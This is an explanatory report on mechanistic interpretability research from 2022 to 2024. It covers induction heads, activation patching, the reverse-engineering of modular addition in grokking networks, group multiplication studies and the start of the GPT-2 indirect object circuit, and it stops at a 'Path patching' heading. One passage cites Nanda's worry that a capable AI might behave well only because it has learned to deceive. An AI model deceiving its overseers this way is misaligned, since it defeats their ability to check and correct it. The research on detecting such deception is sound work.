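# Independent and community research in mechanistic interpretability, 2022 to 2024

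## Mechanistic interpretability at the start of 2022

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained neural network into steps that a person can follow. An automatic training process sets the constants in the network's calculation, called weights or parameters, so its builders can see that it works without knowing how. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the name and first used it publicly in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) in *Mechanistic?*, he wanted to distinguish his work on image classifiers from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. He and several colleagues later moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models. There, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the task in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to a programmer trying to turn "complicated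 binaries into human-readable source code".

Between 2022 and 2024, mechanistic interpretability spread from a few laboratory teams to students, career changers and people living on personal grants. Most of them worked on models small enough to run in a free online notebook or on a single graphics card.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

These models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer takes a text as input and scores every possible continuation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A good model will continue this with "sat".

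The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. The example has nine tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to it, the final vector is a sum, and a researcher can examine how much each part of the model contributed.

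Attention heads move information from one position to another. In simplified form, a head adds this to the residual stream at position i:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and M is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The model computes the attention shares by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from each position up to and including i. Researchers could therefore study which positions a head attends to separately from what it copies, and much of the early progress came from doing so.

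In each layer, an MLP layer follows the heads and processes each position separately through units called neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had made little headway in understanding them, so they studied toy models without MLP layers and called this omission a major weakness of their work. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

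At the second "cat" in the example, the residual stream initially contains only "cat". A model without attention could only base its prediction on the words that tend to follow "cat" in general. Predicting "sat" from the context requires information from earlier in the text, which two attention heads in different layers provide together. The earlier head writes the identity of the previous token into each position, so the position of "sat" now records that it comes after "cat". The later head, called an induction head, attends from the second "cat" to the position with that record and copies "sat" forward, which raises the logit for "sat". The rule it applies (after A B … A, predict B) holds for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared in training. An ordinary single-layer transformer cannot do this, because the later head needs the earlier head's output.

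Anthropic later found a bug in its analysis code that had made even this clear example look slightly simpler than it was. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also take input from another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

### Features, circuits and how to test them

Neel Nanda worked on both Anthropic papers and then left to do independent research. Many newcomers learned the field's terms from his *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token is the last in the phrase Eiffel Tower". Models often represent a feature as a direction in their activations, the numbers they compute on a given text. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. Nanda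 calls both ideas fuzzy, so people can disagree about how complete a circuit is. He counts the induction circuit as end-to-end, meaning that it runs all the way from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that on a stricter reading it is only one piece of the path, because it leaves open how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

Superposition occurs when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions representing these features then overlap, which may explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and why MLP layers were hard to study.

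Researchers test an idea about a circuit by intervening on the model while it runs. In ablation, they remove a component's output or replace it, usually with zero or its average over many texts, to see how the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another to see what that value controls. They usually measure the effect of either method with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives reasons for preferring this measure. An equal boost to both answers cancels out, and partial effects show up even when the top answer stays the same. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so researchers can divide it among components.

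Suppose a researcher wants to know what carries "sat" to the end of the example. She writes a second text that differs in one word, "The cat slept on the mat. The cat", and runs the model on both. She then reruns it on the "slept" text repeatedly, each time replacing one head's output with that head's output from the "sat" run. She scores every run by the logit for "sat" minus the logit for "slept". The numbers below are invented.

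| Run | Logit for "sat" | Logit for "slept" | Difference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slept" text, untouched | 11.0 | 15.0 | −4.0 | 0% |
| "sat" text, untouched | 15.0 | 11.0 | +4.0 | 100% |
| "slept" text, induction head's output copied in at the final "cat" | 14.0 | 12.0 | +2.0 | 75% |
| "slept" text, an unrelated head's output copied in at the final "cat" | 11.1 | 14.9 | −3.8 | 2.5% |
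| "slept" text, previous-token head's output copied in at "slept" | 11.0 | 15.0 | −4.0 | 0% |

The share is the change the patch produced divided by the gap between the two unpatched runs. For the induction head, that is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)), or 0.75. The last row, for the previous-token head, can mislead beginners. Patching this head has no effect, although the head is essential to the mechanism and ablating it would ruin the prediction. The word before "sat" and the word before "slept" are both "cat", so the head writes the same thing in both runs. Patching can only find components whose values differ between the two texts, so the results depend heavily on which pair the researcher chooses.

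The procedure has stayed in use. *For What Reason?* (2026) applies the same three steps to study how models handle causal and contrasting sentences, with "able" and "unable" as the competing answers.

### Why newcomers began with induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's tendency to predict better the further it gets into a text. They counted looser versions of these heads, which match similar rather than identical tokens. They measured in-context learning as the prediction error at the 500th token minus the error at the 50th. In their small models with two or more layers, most of this ability appeared abruptly between one and three billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same period.

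To test whether induction heads caused the sudden improvement or only appeared at the same time, the team changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the token before it, which lets a single layer form an induction head. Unlike an ordinary one-layer model, the altered one went through the sudden improvement. Ablating induction heads in small models also greatly reduced in-context learning. The study covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads, but the full set of ablations was feasible only on the small models. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the team rated its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational.

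Later work has strengthened the case with causal evidence from bigger models than Anthropic had ablated, though only for synthetic patterns and not for in-context learning in general. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zeroing out every induction head in newer models that had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference.

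Induction heads were a practical subject for beginners because anyone could test for them in a model with public weights. By the formal definition, when a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. The usual choice of model was GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with about 124 million parameters. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, ran the test on larger public models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. He used computing power donated by EleutherAI, an open-source research group.

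### Who did the work, and what kept others out

Very few people worked on mechanistic interpretability in early 2022. Elhage and colleagues credit the theory in their paper mainly to conversations among Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Nanda and Olah. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, had begun its own work on language models, partly inspired by Anthropic's, and a few people at OpenAI and DeepMind had related interests. A much larger group of academics also studied the insides of language models but used other names for their work.

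Outsiders could read Anthropic's results, which came with videos and a set of exercises, but learning to produce such results was harder. There was no textbook, and researchers shared much of their know-how in conversations, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still described the most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists. Students looking for a supervisor also had very few experienced people to ask.

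Access to tools was another obstacle. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the internal software behind essentially all of Anthropic's interpretability work. The software let a researcher read or overwrite any value inside a model of any size with a few lines of code. It was only about 1,000 lines long, but it was so closely tied to Anthropic's model code that the company offered to talk to other laboratories about building something similar. People with small models could get by with notebooks and the hooks built into PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. TransformerLens, a free library that Nanda wrote after he left Anthropic, later made this much easier.

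Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the distance from academia partly to historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, but when its practitioners turned to language, they often had not read the earlier work they were continuing. For example, Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in models, although two academic groups had used it in 2020. "Mechanistic" thus acquired four meanings, two technical (an account of causes inside the model, or any look at a model's internals) and two cultural (work by the newer community, or all interpretability research). Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, and their essay shows some of its exasperation, but the citations support their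 claim that its work came first. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Induction heads give that reply some support, since earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time and had not explained how a pair works together.

Until mid-2023, most of the newer community's findings appeared on blogs and forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where much AI safety research is posted and debated. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for people who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Anyone who registered on LessWrong could publish there without a degree or a reviewer's approval, and might get comments from people at the main laboratories. Academics who did not read the forums mostly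 missed this work. The newer community began presenting papers at academic conferences in 2023, including one on a network trained on modular addition and one on how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence.

Many of the forums' readers believed that advanced AI might one day cause a catastrophe, and mechanistic interpretability seemed to offer a way to check whether a system was dangerous. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, Nanda said it would plausibly be hard to tell whether a very capable system behaved well because it was aligned with human aims or because it had learned to deceive. Examining the system's internals might show which. He thought a method that took researchers two years per model would be reasonably useful, and one that took a day much more useful. He also said the work was "just really fun", and that enjoyment probably attracted as many people as the safety argument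 did.

The same worry made some people reluctant to publish, because anyone who understands a network can also build a better one. Nanda called this his best guess at how his own work might do harm. He was less worried about research on small models, the only kind most outsiders could afford.

### How fast the field grew

The surviving counts are incomplete and measure different things. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a November 2022 summary by the AI safety start-up Conjecture, lists the participants in one set of discussions as five organisations and "some independent researchers". Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven pieces of work from 2024 that followed up Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. These are selected examples of work on a single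 method, so eleven is a minimum for that year's output.

In 2024, ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of legitimacy. The best attendance figure is for its successor at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, after the period this report covers. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, reports that more than 600 people attended, counting both researchers and people who were only curious.

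## Reverse-engineering a network that learned modular addition

In early 2022, researchers at OpenAI described an odd pattern in very small networks trained on arithmetic. A network would memorise its training examples and fail on everything else. Long after it had stopped making mistakes on the training examples, it would quite suddenly begin to get unseen ones right. The researchers called this grokking. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), an interactive article from Google, mentions the "flurry of interest" that followed. Nobody could say what had changed inside the network, or why it kept changing after it had stopped making mistakes on its training data.

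Neel Nanda took up the question on his own. In *Interlude*, a post on his blog, he explained that he had left Anthropic a few months earlier and had since been taking time off and "poking around at some independent research". He later admitted that he was on holiday and got "extremely nerd-sniped", and that he came up with his arguments for the project's relevance to AI safety afterwards. A grant programme backed by the cryptocurrency company FTX supported the work. Tom Lieberum, the Amsterdam student who had looked for induction heads in public models, did much of the early work, and Nanda did the rest of the project. Lieberum reproduced grokking on modular subtraction, found that a one-layer transformer was enough to show it, and noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves.

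Nanda and Lieberum posted the result on the Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022 as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, with a link to a notebook containing all the code. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, released in January 2023, was a fuller version with more tests. Three of its five authors (Nanda, Lieberum and Jess Smith) gave their affiliation as "independent researcher". The other two, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt, were at Berkeley.

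### The task and the network

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Nanda trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and kept the rest for testing.

The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It had roughly 227,000 parameters, less than a five-hundredth of GPT-2 small's. Its input was three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and its output was 113 logits at the equals sign. Each number was a separate vocabulary entry, and the network learned all 113 of their vectors from scratch, so nothing in the input encoded the fact that 5 comes after 4.

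Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. At every step, weight decay pulled all the weights slightly towards zero, which penalises solutions that need large weights. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda found that the trained network represents numbers as angles. It adds a and b by combining two rotations. Because a full turn brings a rotation back to its starting point, the sum wraps around at the modulus without a separate step. Let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus, here 113, and k is a whole number. The calculation has three steps.

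1. The embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This takes no calculation, because the table can hold any value for each of the 113 numbers.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

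3. The output weights turn the total angle back by wc for each candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the third expression peaks when c equals a + b modulo p. The network computes this expression for several values of k at once, and the score for c is the weighted sum over k of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

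A clock with seven hours is small enough to work through by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. With k = 1, the angle for 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the angle for 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The two identities give 0.62 and 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of one seventh of a turn, the angle for 1. Step 3 then scores every candidate:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
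|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer already scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.62. The other two values of k also give the right answer a score of 1, and their highest-scoring wrong answers are different. When the scores for all three are added, every wrong answer scores −0.5.

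At p = 113 the near misses are much closer. Whichever k the network uses, some wrong answer lies only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.9985, so the right answer leads by about 0.0015. To turn that into a lead of 10 in the logits, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Nanda's main network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, so a multiplier of around 4 gives a lead of 10.

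Step 2 is the hard one for a network, since its matrices can add and rescale their inputs but cannot multiply two of them together. Attention offers one way round this. A head multiplies its attention shares by the vectors it copies, and in this network both depend on a and b. Two of the four heads formed products in this way, while the other two mainly enlarged the embeddings. The neurons offer another. Each is a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. That bend is enough to create an approximate product:

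ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.70cos(wa) + 0.70cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb)

The last term is the required product, and the single cosines cancel out when the output weights combine many neurons. Nanda had not expected the network to use its ReLUs this way, and he had not thought of the algorithm until he found it in the weights.

### Checking the explanation

Several checks, each of which could have failed, support the claim that the network uses rotation. Periodic patterns in its activations would not be enough on their own, because they could be a side effect of some other method.

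Nanda began by applying a Fourier transform to the embedding. The transform rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a mixture of waves, with 56 possible frequencies. All 56 would be about equally strong in a network that did not use waves, but only six had any real strength in this one, and the neurons used five of them. Nanda did not know why the sixth was there. The matrix from the neurons to the logits had the same structure, and was almost entirely made up of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55%.

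The identities in step 2 also imply that the neurons' output along the cosine direction for k = 14 should be a multiple of cos(wa)cos(wb) minus the same multiple of sin(wa)sin(wb). Nanda and colleagues measured multiples of 44.6 for the cosine term and 43.6 for the sine term. In each of the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation.

The team then ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) on unseen pairs fell by 70%, so what they had removed was noise for this task. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas built from one frequency each, and the loss rose by only 3%. When they deleted the ten output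 directions and kept the rest, the network did worse than blind guessing.

This is unusually strong evidence by the standards of the field, partly because the team could run the network on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model, and could use existing mathematics to describe what they saw. But Nanda could not explain another small, sudden change around epoch 43,000 of the original run, and he chose to analyse a version of the network from before it happened.

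### What happened during training

Nanda told AXRP that he had concentrated on the finished network and that "what happened during training just fell out". Once he had the algorithm, he used two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the same network. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits are restricted to the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network could still do from memory.

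| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high | grows |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat, still high | rises | begins to fall | shrinks |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling | shrinks fast |

During circuit formation, the two ordinary loss curves are flat for 8,000 epochs, but excluded loss shows that the network is still learning. On the training pairs, it relies increasingly on rotation and less on memory. Its test answers stay bad because the leftover memorised material, which is useless on unseen pairs, still interferes with them. The answers improve suddenly when weight decay removes that material, some time after the rotation circuit has formed.

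These curves are evidence against the explanation that a network groks by moving at random among solutions that fit the training data until it happens to reach one that generalises. A random walk would not make steady progress for thousands of epochs. Weight decay seems to drive grokking. With a hundredth of the usual amount, the network took 60 times as long to grok, and without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity it did not grok at all. With enough training pairs, a network had no separate memorising stage, and its training and test losses fell together.

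Nanda also ruled out a rival explanation of grokking for his own networks. Other researchers had linked grokking to sharp spikes in the loss, which they thought moved the network's weights into a new region. He traced the spikes in his runs to a rounding error. The software's usual 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a loss much below one ten-millionth in this calculation, so some training pairs stopped contributing to the updates. With 64-bit arithmetic, the spikes disappeared and the network still grokked.

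The explanation is weaker on why the rotation circuit grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader on the forum, pointed out that a weak early version of the circuit adds weight but helps the network little, so weight decay ought to push against it unless the network can drop some memorised material at the same time. Nanda replied that the network did seem to make this trade, which surprised him, but that he had not investigated enough to be confident. Researchers also have to know the final algorithm before they can define the measures, and the measures do not predict when the jump will come.

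Nanda and Lieberum also suggested, as speculation, that sudden changes might accompany the formation of any circuit whose parts are useful only in combination, and that the smooth loss curve of a large model might be the sum of many small sudden changes. They had some support from a small transformer that learned to add five-digit numbers, in which the loss on each digit of the answer dropped suddenly at a different time. Nanda later wrote that the idea needed much more evidence from real language models.

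### A second way to add

Nanda's team checked four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used rotation, but with three or four key frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies varied between networks. This suggested, but did not establish, that neural networks in general learn modular addition this way.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that Nanda's algorithm is one of several that a network can learn for modular addition. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The kind with ordinary attention learned Nanda's algorithm, which they named the Clock. In the other kind, they fixed the attention so that it did not depend on the input, which removed a convenient means of multiplying. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but then used a different method to add them.

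The second method, which the team called the Pizza, starts from the midpoint between a and b on the circle. By a standard identity, that midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. This requires absolute values, which ReLUs can compute easily. The score for c becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)). The drawback is that the factor in front shrinks towards zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

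On the seven-hour clock, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. With k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases. The Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22.

That difference made the two methods easy to tell apart. In the networks with fixed attention, after the team isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, such a network got only 32.8% of sums right, since it failed on pairs opposite each other. Three circles brought it to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. This gives a separate explanation for why Pizza networks use several frequencies. Networks between the two designs switched sharply from one method to the other as the team varied their width and the strength of their attention, though some used neither method.

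This left Nanda's account of his own network intact but narrowed what anyone could infer from it. It also casts doubt on a smaller claim in the original post, where Nanda and Lieberum reported that a plain network with no attention learned "the same algorithm". Their evidence was that its neurons formed a cluster for every possible frequency and that its input and output weights had a simple form when rewritten as waves. The Pizza also starts and ends with sines and cosines, so waves in the weights do not show which method a network uses. Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network is equivalent to a plain network of this general type, and it used the Pizza.

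Later researchers held such explanations to a stricter standard, asking whether they let someone prove a guarantee about a small model's accuracy with less work than running every input. Applying this standard to some Pizza networks showed that the ReLUs carry out a form of numerical integration, adding up many small contributions to approximate an integral. Nanda's analysis and the work on the Pizza had each shown, in different ways, that the neurons produce the right products, but neither had explained the ReLUs well enough to support a proof.

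### From addition to other operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group, in which doing one reordering after another always gives one of the same 120. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) grew out of a conversation at a party about whether Nanda's result extended to such groups. Bilal Chughtai did most of the work in the SERI MATS mentorship programme, under Nanda's supervision.

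They proposed that networks represent each element of a group as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. For addition on a clock, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, and the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which matches Nanda's formula. His algorithm would then be a special case of a general one.

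For the shuffles of five objects, two such matrix families explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and the same three phases of training appeared. The team then trained networks on seven groups. Every network seemed to use the general algorithm, but the matrices varied from run to run, even with identical data and design. Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality, meaning that the family of solutions can be predicted but not the particular one. The result was mixed because one motive for studying tiny models is the hope that their circuits will also appear in large ones.

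Stander, Yu and colleagues at EleutherAI then repeated the experiment on shuffles and came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number that records whether a shuffle is odd or even. Instead, each neuron tested whether the combined shuffle had a certain property, such as putting a given object in a given place. The set of shuffles with that property is called a coset. The neuron receives one number from the first shuffle and one from the second, and training has tuned these numbers to cancel to exactly zero when the combined shuffle is in the coset. With five objects and five places, there are 25 object-place pairs to test, and the results together identify one of the 120 possible shuffles.

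The coset account predicts some odd things, and the team tested them on 128 trained networks:

| Change to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% |
| Flip the sign of one input's numbers | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both inputs' numbers | 100% |
| Replace every ReLU with an absolute value | 100% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. If the network relies on whether two numbers cancel, a neuron should work better when it responds to any non-zero total, positive or negative. Using absolute values in this way cut the loss from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion, although the network had never trained with them. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Stander and colleagues could also explain why the earlier evidence for that account had looked so good. The number of cosets that two shuffles share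 rises and falls with the trace that Chughtai's team had measured, so the logits would fit both theories.

For shuffles, the coset explanation has better evidence and largely replaces the matrix one. It does not displace Nanda's result on addition, because exact cosets of this kind require smaller groups inside the main one, and addition modulo a prime such as 113 has none that would help. The two sides appear to have been on good terms. The coset paper thanks Chughtai for discussions, and Nanda for telling the team to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Two careful teams nevertheless interpreted the same tiny network differently, even though they had a complete list of its possible inputs.

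Other follow-ups stayed closer to the original task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) covers modular subtraction, multiplication and polynomials, for which a neat formula like Nanda's does not always exist. It introduces two looser measures of progress. One measures how few frequencies dominate a layer, and the other how far the waves lean towards pure sines or pure cosines. The first tracks grokking well for addition and the second for multiplication. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) tests whether networks become easier to interpret when each weight can take only two or three values. These networks grokked in much the same way as ordinary ones and tended to learn similar wave-based methods, but the extra noise made them harder to interpret.

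Many readers cared most about whether language models also add this way. Nanda and Lieberum listed this as future work in 2022 and explained one practical obstacle. GPT-3's tokeniser cuts a long number into pieces of irregular length, so the digits do not reach the model in fixed places. They suggested looking first for waves in base 100, because many of the pieces have two digits.

### Rerunning it, and what it did for recruitment

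Repeating the study takes very little computing power. The notebook runs in a browser, and readers can download saved versions of the network from different stages of training instead of training it themselves. Nanda and Lieberum recommended the problem to newcomers for this reason. As a first project, they suggested training a transformer on modular subtraction, working out what the matching algorithm should be, and then looking for it. Nanda also advertised for a research assistant in the same post.

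Learning to follow the analysis takes longer. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, describes trying to replicate it with a partner at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, after their group had gone through most of ARENA, a course in technical AI safety skills. The replication was an optional track in the course and "felt like a step up in difficulty" from the rest.

Nanda reviewed the work's influence in a forum post less than a year after the 2023 paper. He thought its main achievement was to prove that mechanistic interpretability was possible, and that much of its value came from drawing people into the field. He noted that the paper had more than 100 citations, although he called a good share of them "semi-fake" because the citing papers mentioned it only to show that the field existed. His Twitter announcement had about 300,000 views. The paper was also one of the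 first two peer-reviewed papers on mechanistic interpretability at a leading machine-learning conference. At least one person he mentored through MATS had entered the field because of it, and one of the researchers who worked on proofs about small models has said the same.

Those are two people, and nobody has counted the others. The follow-up papers are better evidence that the study gave people problems to work on, though not all of them came from newcomers. Two of the researchers who wrote *The Clock and the Pizza* had been publishing on grokking before Nanda's post appeared. Chughtai's project more closely fits the idea that the study drew newcomers into the field, since he was on a training programme and took up a question the study had opened.

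In the same review, Nanda argued that people overrated the results. He described his techniques as "super specific" to modular addition and not much use on real models. He also considered grokking fragile, because it appeared only when the amount of data was just right and the network saw the same examples repeatedly, whereas large language models rarely see an example twice. He thought readers underestimated how much harder even a one-layer language model would be. When a commenter on the original post called it some of the most significant alignment work of recent years, he thanked them but disagreed. By the time of the review, he regarded research on toy algorithmic tasks as "largely played out" and had moved his own work and that of the people he supervised to language models.

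## The indirect object circuit and causal scrubbing

Nanda had explained a network that only did modular addition and had fewer than 13,000 possible inputs. In November 2022, Redwood Research published a comparable account of a language model completing ordinary English sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name at the end of a sentence, and traced most of the behaviour to 26 of its 144 attention heads. The paper lists Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt under Redwood, with Berkeley as a second affiliation for Steinhardt, but doesn't give their positions or experience. Nanda went through the paper with Wang, Variengien and Conmy in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, and called it "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real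 model.

Before the end of the year, Redwood also released causal scrubbing, a general procedure for testing explanations of this kind. Variengien later applied it to the indirect object circuit, which scored much worse than it had in the original paper.

### The task

The paper's example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object, so the team called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, drawing names from a list of 100, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

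The team chose the task largely because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They compared this choice to searching under a streetlight, and warned that a behaviour picked because it looked explainable is probably easier to explain than most.

### Seven groups of heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is a head in the tenth layer. The circuit has seven groups:

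| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and supply the same information |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
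| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when a researcher removes the name movers |

Later heads in the circuit use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to the earlier occurrence. This is unusual because, on the standard account, an induction head at the second "John" would raise the logit for "went", the word that followed the first "John". The team did not work out how the induction heads produce the pointer. It could only guess that the negative name movers might limit the penalty for a confident mistake.

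The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate the two, the team copied the heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", swapping the first two names leaves "John" as the repeated name but moves its first appearance to where "Mary" was. Outputs from swapped sentences lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Outputs from sentences with the original order but different names lowered it only to 2.45. Both signals matter, but position matters more. The position signal seems to be relative, based on the distance between the two mentions of "John", because outputs from sentences with extra text in front barely changed the logit difference.

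### Path patching

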